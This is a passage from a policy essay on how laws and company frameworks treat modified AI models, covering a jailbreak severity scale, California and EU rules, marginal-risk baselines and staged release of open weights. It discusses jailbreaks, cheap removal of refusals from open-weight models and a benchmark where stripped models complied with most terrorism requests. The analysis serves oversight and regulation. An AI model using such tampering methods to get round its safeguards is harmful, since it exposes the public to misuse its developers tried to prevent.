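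The floor rule does not prevent this problem. It stops a developer from talking down a level after the calculation, but most of the judgement goes into the four scores, especially the first. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, writes with his co-authors that laboratories already dispute the severity of what outside researchers report and decide for themselves when to fix it. Resilient Cyber raises the same conflict of interest and would prefer to see the work merge with that of an independent body such as OWASP, a software security group that is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. (The author is a founding member of that project.)

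Resilient Cyber also notes that the US government's cybersecurity agency no longer sets repair deadlines by CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws on which Anthropic modelled its proposal. The agency now uses a method that takes more account of circumstances, such as whether attackers are exploiting the flaw. The CJS scale similarly omits what the jailbroken model is connected to. The same technique is far more dangerous against a model that can act on a company's live systems than against a customer service chatbot.

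CNAS proposes that government agencies do the rating. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, and the NSA would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and judge it on four axes. Three of these roughly match Anthropic's. The fourth, "depth", is whether the jailbreak keeps working through a long conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. Depth seems worth adding because a real attack takes many steps. In late November 2026, Anthropic's page still described the CJS scale as an early draft.

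### How far the scale measures ease of modification

Ease of weaponization and discoverability both measure effort, so the scale is partly an ease-of-modification standard. It would need several changes before a regulator could use it to classify models.

The CJS scale rates one known jailbreak at a time, rather than the best method that can be found within a given budget, so a model has no CJS level until someone finds a jailbreak. A regulator could apply the scale to the results of a fixed amount of red-teaming before release, but would have to set that amount itself because the draft doesn't specify one.

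Adding the scores also lets a high score for ease offset a low score for danger. A jailbreak that helps experts a great deal but takes months of specialist work to find may get a lower total than one that helps only slightly and is on a public website. That ranking may be sensible for deciding which fault to repair first, but not for deciding whether a model is dangerous in the hands of a well-funded group, which can spend months searching. A fixed modification budget avoids this trade-off.

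The scale covers only cybersecurity jailbreaks. It does not rate fine-tuning or theft of the weights, even though someone who stole Fable 5's weights could run the model without its classifiers and would have only its trained refusals left to remove. The scale also does not cover failures of access control. Tom's Hardware reports that in April outsiders used information from a data breach to reach the restricted Mythos model without a jailbreak.

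Raters could apply the same axes to a file that removes the refusals from an open-weight model. If the file was public and worked on most requests, it would score high for breadth, ease and discoverability, so its level would depend mainly on capability gain. The developer of an open-weight model can't give every user a fix at once, as Anthropic did for Fable 5 when it answered the Amazon report with a new classifier in less than three weeks. Raters would therefore have to treat the lack of a fix as the normal case instead of an optional reason to raise the level.

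## What AI laws and company policies require for modified models

Raters can apply the CJS scale only after someone has found a jailbreak. Legislators and companies have to decide earlier, usually before a model's release, who is responsible for what others may do to it and how much of that the developer must test for. Five recent texts differ on these questions.

| Text | Which modifications count | Who answers for them | Effort assumed | What follows |
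|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Any change to the model's capabilities | Original developer, up to a compute and cost line | Not stated | No release if the risk is unreasonable |
| SB 53 (California, in force) | "Substantial" changes by a developer | Developer that makes the change | Not stated | A new public report |
| EU guidelines on modifiers (2025) | Training with over a third of the original compute | The modifier | Not stated | A provider's duties |
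| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Anything that relevant misusers could do to raise performance | Original developer | Whatever those misusers could manage | Testing before release |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | None mentioned | Nobody named | Not stated | Voluntary government review |

Only the Code of Practice bases testing on what an attacker could do, but it doesn't specify how much money, time or skill to assume the attacker has.

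### California's line between a copy and a new model

The California legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill, archived online by AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), is still worth studying because it dealt with modification directly. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It defined a "post-training modification" as a change to such a model's capabilities "by any means", including fine-tuning, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards, and combination with other software. The definition therefore included removing a safeguard, drawing out an existing ability and teaching a new one.

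Under the bill, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties. Otherwise, the bill generally treated a modified copy as a "derivative" for which the original developer remained responsible. The bill's main threshold implies a price of $100 million for 10^26 operations, so 3 × 10^25 would cost about $30 million. The red-teamer stripped Kimi K2.5's refusals for under $500, far less than it would cost to create a new covered model by fine-tuning.

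Before training began, the developer had to write a safety protocol that described in detail how its tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also had to re-evaluate its safeguards every year.

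The bill didn't specify how skilled or well funded a modifier the tests should assume, so "unreasonable" would have caused much the same problem as "easily" did in Executive Order 14110. An early version specified the modifier's skill but not their budget or time. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, that version counted a "hazardous capability" even if it appeared only after fine-tuning and other changes after training. It referred to changes by outside experts who were trying to demonstrate the ability.

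The bill's final wording also contains what looks like a drafting error. In July 2024, derivatives included copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also describes a limit based on computing alone. Legislators later added the $10 million figure to both definitions. In AGORA's copy, a fine-tuned model is a derivative if the fine-tuning stayed within the compute limit and its cost "exceeds" $10 million. Read literally, this excludes a copy fine-tuned for $200, which is the case the bill most needed to cover. A court might have read the clause to include such copies, since the bill elsewhere lists the removal of safeguards as a modification, but a developer's lawyers would have argued for the literal reading.

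Holding the original developer responsible for cheap modifications makes sense because the developer can test the model before release and can withhold the weights, whereas the person who fine-tunes a downloaded copy may be impossible to find. This is harder to defend for the most expensive modifications left to the original developer. Someone who spends $20 million on further training creates much of the danger, and the original developer can't easily foresee what the model will learn from the new data.

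### State laws that rely on companies' own promises

SB 53, which took effect in California in January 2026, requires much less. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A developer must publish a report on each new model and on any "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which explains how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The company that modifies a model therefore makes that decision itself. SB 53 doesn't require developers to test how outsiders could modify their models, as SB 1047 would have.

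California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A law of this kind gives companies a reason to promise little. For example, a company that doesn't fine-tune a model to remove its refusals may be in violation if its framework says testers "will" do this for each model, but probably isn't if the framework says they "may".

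New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. The New York law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's SB 53 allows 15 days. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have required developers to test whether a model could become more dangerous if someone modified it, ran it with more computing power or combined it with other software. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to SB 53.

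The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits should make it harder for a company to ignore its promises about testing. But if auditors measure a company only against its own framework, they will have no standard for checking anything the framework doesn't cover.

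### Europe's one-third line

The European Union's AI Act puts most duties on a model's "provider", normally the company that developed it. Providers have extra duties if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Act doesn't specify when somebody who modifies a model becomes the provider of the result. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing trained the original, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

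The Commission chose a relative line because the same modification takes more computing on a larger model. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters $N$ multiplied by the amount of training data. If the original developer trained on $D$ tokens and the modifier trains the whole model on $d$ more, then

$$\frac{\text{compute for the modification}}{\text{compute for the original}}\approx\frac{N\times d}{N\times D}=\frac{d}{D}$$

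The size of the model cancels out, so a modifier crosses the threshold by training on more than a third as much text as the original developer used. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is more than 5 trillion. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens in their long attempt to restore filtered knowledge, and other researchers have removed refusals with a few dozen examples.

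The gap in cost is just as wide. Suppose training the original model took 10^25 operations, and a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second. A third of the original training would then take about 930,000 chip-hours, or $2.8 million at $3 an hour. The actual cost would be higher because chips never run at full speed. The $500 that would cover the work on Kimi K2.5 buys about 170 chip-hours, less than one five-thousandth as many.

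So the threshold covers modifications that use a lot of compute, while the danger measured so far comes mostly from ones that use little. This is partly deliberate. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and calls the criterion forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* explains that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so that most companies can build on existing models without much regulation. The threshold is a reasonable way to decide who should keep documents about training data, because a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records shouldn't have to do as much documentation as a leading laboratory.

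The one-third compute threshold would fail as a test of danger. Someone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model and posts the result online has arguably changed its systemic risk a great deal, which is one of the changes named in the general test. But the FAQ treats the threshold as decisive, and on that reading this person has none of a provider's duties. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could eventually take a different view.

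The original provider faces stricter demands. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by saying that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the provider can foresee smaller modifications and should take them into account, much as under SB 1047. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that a provider's own later fine-tuning never creates a new model, so the provider can't escape its earlier duties by calling an updated version something else. The provider also can't avoid the systemic-risk category by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission accepts arguments that a model lacks the most advanced capabilities, but it counts safeguards only as part of the provider's later duty to reduce the risk.

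The EU could instead decide whether a modified model counts as new by how much its behaviour has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, sets out two approaches. Testers could compare the original and modified models directly, by their overall capabilities or their answers to individual questions, or they could rely on proxies such as the amount of computing and data used for fine-tuning. A direct comparison would reveal that a model had stopped refusing requests about weapons, even if the modification took little computing. It would also require testing thousands of modified models, most of them harmless, which helps explain the appeal of a proxy.

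The Act regulates AI systems separately from the models inside them, and the rules for systems depend partly on purpose. The Brussels think tank CERRE points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that a system designed for an ordinary use can become "high-risk" when someone repurposes it for a sensitive field. This rule may work for a company that turns a chatbot into a recruitment tool, but it is unlikely to stop a modifier who hides a harmful purpose.

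### Testing to match a realistic attacker

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives more attention to modifications that take few resources. It is a voluntary code that providers can sign to show they meet the Act's requirements. Providers that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in July 2025, must show compliance another way. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the underlying rules.

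Signatories must test models with at least state-of-the-art elicitation. The Code's examples are more computing during the test, better scaffolding and tools, fine-tuning, and prompt engineering. At a minimum, testers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". They must also match the tools and software that people are likely to use with the model. The Code therefore bases the budget $B$ in the earlier formula on a plausible attacker. Export officials don't do this for a rocket, and the Sixth Circuit didn't do it for a rifle.

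The Code also lists vulnerability to the "adversarial removal of guardrails" among possible sources of systemic risk. If the case for releasing a model depends on a safeguard, signatories must test that safeguard against attacks such as fine-tuning or jailbreaks, and consider how likely it is to weaken in future. Evaluators should get access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model (one that follows instructions without refusing), if one exists. They also need enough computing power, staff and time, and the Code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests. Signatories must normally include independent external evaluators.

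A signatory to the Code must update its report to the EU's AI Office if the model's capabilities change through further training, new tools or more computing during use. It must also do so if better evaluation methods appear or something else seriously undermines the original tests. For its most capable models, it must normally also send an update every six months. A cheaper method of removing refusals should therefore lead to a fresh assessment, though for an open-weight model this would come too late to limit who has the weights.

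The main weakness is that the provider writes the scenario. A company that imagines a lone amateur with a chat window has to match only that amateur's methods, while one that imagines a well-funded group has to fine-tune the model properly. Both could claim to have matched the relevant misuser. In its study of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill and a seven-figure computing budget, but the Code doesn't require other providers to assume the same attacker. The AI Office can challenge a poor choice, but this would be easier if the Code set a minimum attacker budget for each kind of risk.

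The Code also calls for risk levels with built-in safety margins, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A margin could allow for methods that testers didn't try or that nobody has invented yet, but it is again up to the provider to justify its size.

### American guidance and a classified benchmark

NIST's draft guidance on misuse was the closest American counterpart to the Code. The institute published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. It advised developers to have red teams check whether attackers could get around a model's safeguards. It also suggested leaving a safety margin between the estimated risk and the most they would accept, with a larger margin for more severe or less certain risks. The drafts let developers set the numbers, as the Code does, but unlike the Code they were not backed by law.

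The Trump administration took a different course in Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the decision. Developers can ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

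All of this is voluntary. The section on model releases expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models, but the Commerce Department imposed one on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export law ten days after Trump signed the order. The definition covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The order doesn't mention modified models, fine-tuning or the removal of safeguards.

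Vinh Nguyen, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the definition will be the hardest part of the order to carry out. *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* (Ferren and Nguyen) includes his argument that leading AI systems "do not have fixed capability ceilings", because their abilities shift with fine-tuning, supporting software and the setting they are used in. A model that looks unremarkable when tested alone could become a powerful hacking tool once connected to an automated system with access to real networks. He would therefore apply the label to whole systems, including their data and software. He also warns that too broad a definition would exhaust the few people able to do the evaluations.

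AISI's finding that a higher token limit alone lets models complete much longer hacking tasks supports his premise. But a benchmark can still be useful. A model may have no single ceiling, but it has a best score at a given budget, and the NSA could fix the budget before setting the threshold. Looking at whole systems would help with products that a developer builds itself, but not with systems that strangers assemble after release. The government can anticipate those only by testing the model with the tools such people could get.

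Keeping the tests secret stops developers from designing models to pass them, as Nvidia designed chips to fit published limits, and stops attackers from learning which tasks the government considers dangerous. But outsiders also can't tell whether the NSA tests models with their refusals intact, with the refusals removed or after fine-tuning. The agency could publish this and the budget without revealing any of the tasks.

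Matthew Ferren, also of the Council, expects it to be hard to build a model that can't help with hacking and is still worth buying. Other developers may soon match whatever a reviewed model can do, and researchers have already used open-weight systems to reproduce some of Mythos's methods of finding vulnerabilities. He argues that the review mainly gives defenders a head start, and that 30 days isn't much time when many organisations are slow to install security fixes.

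### What the companies promise and what they report

SB 53 and the EU Code both rely on companies' own frameworks, so the wording of those frameworks matters a good deal. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) listed the then-current versions, including Anthropic's 2.2, OpenAI's 2, Google DeepMind's 3.0 and Meta's 1.1. Anthropic replaced its version in February 2026, so comparisons based on that list describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025.

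All four companies addressed elicitation in their written policies. OpenAI's framework called for testing a version that rarely refuses, with the best available scaffolding, and for fine-tuning it if the company planned to release the weights. It treated any result as a lower bound on the model's capability. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy assumed that jailbreaks and theft of the weights were possible, so it called for testing without safety training. Google DeepMind planned to add scaffolding and, as a safety margin, to set alert thresholds that a model would reach before it became critically dangerous. Meta planned to test a version with the tools and scaffolding that an attacker might use.

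Stelling and colleagues, of the non-profit SaferAI, graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria in December 2025. One criterion is close to the definition of latent capability. To score well on it, a framework has to justify why the company's tests would find the most that realistic attackers, with the resources they have, could get out of the model, and give details such as the amount of computing used for fine-tuning. Another criterion covers how the company allows for improvements after training, including the size of any margin for methods that appear after testing. The table shows these grades beside the elicitation that companies reported for one model each, as listed in Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

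| Company | Grade for matching attackers' effort | Grade for later improvements | Reported elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 25% | GPT-5: helpful-only versions and custom training "where relevant", up to 12 attempts at hacking tasks |
| Anthropic | 75% | 50% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: helpful-only versions in weapons tests, repeated attempts, tools |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 25% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: scaffolding, tools, 10 to 50 attempts at hacking tasks; no helpful-only version listed |
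| Meta | 50% | 25% | Llama 4: none listed |

Microsoft scored 75% for matching attackers' effort, G42 50% and Amazon 25%. The other five companies, including xAI and NVIDIA, scored zero.

All seven companies that scored above zero for matching attackers' effort scored lower on accounting for later improvements, where the highest score was 50%. Anthropic earned that score by taking widely available enhancements into account, and Microsoft by promising to re-test its models at least every six months to see what new fine-tuning and tools had added. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on committing to track changes outside the model, such as the falling cost of elicitation. Google DeepMind scored 50% and Meta 25%, partly for recognising that money may become less of an obstacle to misuse. Removing a model's refusals has become far cheaper since 2022, so a company that never revisits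 its assumptions will soon be testing against an attacker weaker than the real ones.

The grades measure what companies wrote down, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it promises. The gap may be wide at Meta. Its framework earned half marks for matching attackers, but the institute found no elicitation reported for Llama 4, an open-weight model that anyone could fine-tune. It also found none for two other open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. Missing reports don't prove that nobody ran the tests, but the companies that reported the most effort mostly kept their weights private, which gives outsiders fewer ways to modify the models.

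None of the frameworks sets a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. A company that does include numbers in a voluntary policy may later remove them. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in cyber tests after its release in July 2025. The final framework, published that August, omitted those thresholds.

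OpenAI and Anthropic also both reserved the right to judge their safeguards by the practices of other developers. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival had already released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection, on the theory that Anthropic's own model would then add little to the risk.

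## Comparing a modified model with what is already available

The main objection to a latent-capability standard is that it could amount to a ban on publishing model weights. People can easily remove the refusals from nearly every strong open-weight model. If a regulator ignores the refusals, the developer of a model with dangerous knowledge can pass only by removing the knowledge or keeping the weights private. The usual way to soften the standard is to count only the danger that a model adds to what people can already get, following the reasoning in Anthropic's 2025 policy.

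The strength of the objection depends on what the law does with the models it covers. A legislature could require only reporting, as President Biden did in 2023, and many small models would probably stay below the threshold even after modification. But if the law forbids releasing covered models, the objection is correct, and the most capable open-weight models would be the first to be barred.

### The case for open release

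Supporters of open weights set out their case in July 2026 in an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Mozilla also signed. At the time, some American officials were suggesting export controls on Chinese open models (MacCarthy, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, 2026). Google and OpenAI joined the letter over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

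The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on an advanced model without training their own or paying the highest prices for every task. Customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on a single supplier. Attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they point out that outsiders can breach closed models too, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

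Many of the signatories make money from open models, but the research argument has good independent support. Thinking Machines, which publishes such models, says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is only because they could study open weights directly. Most of the tampering experiments described earlier would have been impossible on hosted models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* adds the political argument that an AI can truly be its user's property only if its weights are open.

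The economic benefits are harder to measure. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) finds few studies of open-weight models themselves and relies partly on an estimate that open-source software in general will contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run.

### Marginal risk in 2024 and 2026

*Marginal risk* is the danger that a release adds to what already exists. The term's main official statement in the United States is NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which came out of the consultation that Executive Order 14110 required. The agency counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

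- It is greater than the risk from similar models with closed weights.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the open models already in circulation.

In terms of the earlier formula, a regulator would subtract a baseline $b$ from the modified model's score to get $C(m,B)-b$. If a stripped model only repeats what a search engine finds, the difference is zero. NTIA wanted to avoid restricting open models more tightly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one, a point that people who cite marginal risk tend to leave out.

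NTIA concluded that the evidence justified neither restricting open weights nor ruling out future restrictions. Its *Recommendations* proposed that the government set a threshold for each risk and monitor the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it. NTIA also saw a problem with waiting for evidence, because most research covers models that are already public and proof of danger might come only after the dangerous weights had been released.

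The time between a model's hosted release and the publication of its weights can now be very short. Moonshot AI began offering Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026. A week later, British and American government testers reported that it completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American systems. Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July, four days after that report.

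American policy has nevertheless stayed close to NTIA's position. MacCarthy writes that the government's new voluntary review apparently excludes open-weight models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, writes that there was no blanket ban on Chinese open-weight models as of mid-October. If Congress required a licence to publish weights, courts might have to decide whether weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers that question unsettled and would build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme.

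Developers use marginal risk in their own release decisions. Before publishing its Inkling models, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions that complied with harmful requests and tested them on biology, chemistry and hacking. These versions did no better than existing open-weight models, so the company decided that release was unlikely to add material risk. It called such a finding "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether Inkling was easier to customise or use for harm. This is a sensible way to assess marginal risk, because the company tested the kind of model that someone could make by modifying Inkling.

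### How small steps add up

Thinking Machines compared Inkling with the open models available at the time, a *moving baseline* that rises whenever somebody publishes a stronger model. A *fixed baseline* stays at what attackers could do on a chosen date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, even if each increase looks acceptable by itself.

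In the invented series below, attackers can score 40 on a test of a dangerous task before the first release. One regulator allows each model to score up to 5 points more than the best model already available. Another allows up to 15 points more than the original 40.

| Release | Score after modification | Above the previous best | Above the original 40 | Moving baseline | Fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
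| A | 44 | 4 | 4 | Pass | Pass |
| B | 48 | 4 | 8 | Pass | Pass |
| C | 53 | 5 | 13 | Pass | Pass |
| D | 57 | 4 | 17 | Pass | Fail |
| E | 61 | 4 | 21 | Pass | Fail |
| F | 66 | 5 | 26 | Pass | Fail |

The first regulator never refuses a release, yet attackers end up 26 points better off. If $C_0$ is the starting score and $C_i$ is the score of release $i$, the steps always add up to the whole distance:

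$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(C_i-C_{i-1})=C_n-C_0$$

If each release can add 5 points, $n$ releases can add $5n$ points, so the rule limits only the speed of the increase. A developer with a model that scores 66 could publish weaker versions first, each raising the available level enough to permit the next.

A moving baseline also lets the least careful developer set the standard for the rest. Özcan and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as a possible weapons risk, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure how much a model can help with weapons, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous. If they were, DeepSeek's release would have lowered the marginal risk of every similar model released later.

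The fixed baseline has the opposite fault. Suppose a foreign company publishes model F despite the regulator. Blocking D then protects almost nobody and deprives researchers and businesses of a useful model. A baseline may also need to change because defences have improved, as happened with Log4Shell. Defences against a pathogen usually take much longer to build, so a regulator has less reason to relax the limit for biology.

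A regulator could use the moving comparison to judge whether refusing a particular release would achieve anything, and the fixed one to measure how far the total has risen. If the total passes its limit while every release looks harmless, the regulator should at least have to decide openly whether to accept the new level.

A baseline should include a hosted model's abilities only to the extent that attackers can use them. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws. This beat Claude Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Using Fable 5's score as the baseline could understate what publishing GLM-5.3's weights would add, because someone who downloads the weights doesn't have to get past classifiers, as a user of Fable 5 does.

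*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by Tse, Galeev and colleagues at Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, has this problem. It proposes testing open models most intensively if they exceed the best closed models, and lightly if they fall well below them. As closed models improve, an open model with the same dangerous ability would qualify for lighter testing, even though attackers may be no better able to use the closed models than before. The framework partly compensates with "red lines" that no release may cross and periodic reviews of the cumulative trend.

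### A benchmark with web search as the baseline

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, compared AI models with web search in a pilot benchmark published in July 2026. Its director, Adam Hadley, describes the method in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism. The team graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests for help with terrorism. Each request came in three versions, which stated a harmful purpose, stated no purpose, or claimed to be for research. For the baseline, an automated system ran equivalent web searches to gather what a competent person could find in a similar time. The graders judged how much the model's answer added to these results, which they called "uplift".

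About a third of the responses gave usable help beyond the search results. Models fully refused 57% of requests, and in another 15% they began by refusing but then supplied the content. When the stated purpose changed from harm to research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. Open-weight models were not consistently less safe than closed ones, and Anthropic's Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 ranked safest.

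Two of the models were public versions that other people had modified to remove refusals, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. These figures measure only willingness to comply, and Hadley notes that removing refusals can damage a model.

Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information online. In 2024, NTIA found that no model, open or closed, offered such help for the first four kinds of weapon. The two findings aren't strictly comparable, since Hadley's category includes conventional explosives and counts a model after a single such answer. Still, a regulator can no longer assume NTIA's finding describes current models.

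Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) calls its results a conservative floor. The pilot used single English questions, without jailbreaks or follow-ups, and covered only 26 of about 150 types of misuse. A persistent user would probably get more out of the models. But the results aren't a floor on real-world danger, because the team graded text and did not test whether anyone could carry out an attack with it. The benchmark also doesn't measure what a new model adds to older ones. This is an advantage for a cumulative measure, since a model's score doesn't improve just because a rival has published something equally dangerous.

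Hadley considers open models among the most valuable developments in AI and does not want to ban them. He wants developers to try removing their own safeguards before release and publish the results. He knew of no major open-weight release with such a test, but he overlooked OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss. Thinking Machines described its own test of Inkling the same month his article appeared.

### Weights that nobody can recall

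Mistral published one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Nobody can take back weights once they are released, however they were released, so cheaper modifications that people invent later will work on them too. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower tested capability than a hosted one. OpenAI reached a different conclusion for gpt-oss. Because the company could do little after release, Wallace and colleagues gave more weight than in earlier releases to what the model added to existing technology.

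Both views fit into one expression. Let $C_t(m,B)$ be what the model can do with the methods known at time $t$, and $b_t$ what attackers could do at that time without it. The most danger the model ever adds after its release at $t_0$ is

$$\max_{t\ge t_0}\left[C_t(m,B)-b_t\right]$$

Suppose a modified model scores 55 at release against a baseline of 50, and better methods raise its score to 70 two years later. The old model then adds 20 points if the baseline is still 50, but only 2 if other models have raised it to 68. Later modifications therefore matter most when a model stays ahead of everything else attackers can get. Supporters of open release can fairly say that such a lead seldom lasts long, but it often ends because another developer has published stronger weights, which lets each developer use the next release to excuse its own.

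MacCarthy argues that the contrast between open and hosted models is overstated, because fine-tuning and distillation can defeat hosted models' safeguards too. He concludes that open and closed models should face the same safety reviews.

He is right that safeguards on both can fail, and how easily they fail differs only in degree. Developers' options after a failure differ much more. Anthropic could withdraw and repair Fable 5, but no developer can do that for copies on other people's machines. The same is true of stolen or distilled copies of a hosted model, though.

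MacCarthy also rejects the claim that a ban on dangerous open weights would be unenforceable. Most people download weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also thinks controls can work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. This is most plausible for the largest models, which nobody can run at home. However, Hadley warns that someone could offer a stripped model as a hosted service from a country with permissive laws, and MacCarthy acknowledges that foreign servers are the real enforcement problem. He proposes cooperating with China, which would take time to arrange.

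### Releasing a model in stages

Several authors reject the choice between publishing weights and locking them away. Özcan and colleagues would leave most models open and restrict only those above a safety threshold. Approved researchers could download these, as they now apply for sensitive medical data from UK Biobank, or work with them in a closed environment without receiving the weights. If no form of open release is safe, they would not allow one. Thinking Machines proposes similar stages for hosted access. Together, the two proposals give a developer these options:

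| Form of access | Who can modify the model | What the developer can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, for selected partners | Nobody outside, except through prompts and tools | Watch use and close accounts |
| Hosted, for the public | As above | As above, with far more users to watch |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers, on the company's servers | Screen the training, keep filters and close accounts |
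| Download for approved researchers | The researchers | Check applicants, but not recall a leaked copy |
| Public download | Anyone | Very little |

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer may publish the weights of a green model, but only if modified versions, including ones without refusals, also pose an acceptable risk. Yellow models get restricted or staged access, and red ones stay unreleased. Under this scheme, an open-weight model's refusals count for almost nothing, but many models could still be public because they add little danger even without refusals.

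Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, first giving the model to vetted security partners and publishing the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that a researcher at Concordia AI believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai also listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, which their maintainers could then fix.

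A delay helps only if people use it to reduce the danger. Two weeks may be enough to fix some of the worst software flaws, but it would do almost nothing to reduce the danger from a model that can help make a pathogen. The proposals are also vague about when a model may move to the next stage. Özcan and colleagues look to government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds, and Thinking Machines lists the evidence needed for each step as one of its open questions.

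## How a workable test could be written and run

A regulator could build a standard on the earlier formula for latent capability and use it to decide when a model may move to the next stage of release. The regulator would first have to specify which modifications count, who is assumed to make them, and what the threshold, baseline and legal consequence are.

No regulator has adopted such a standard. Most of the parts below come from existing laws and research, but the three budgets, the treatment of the baseline, the consequences and the overall combination are new proposals.

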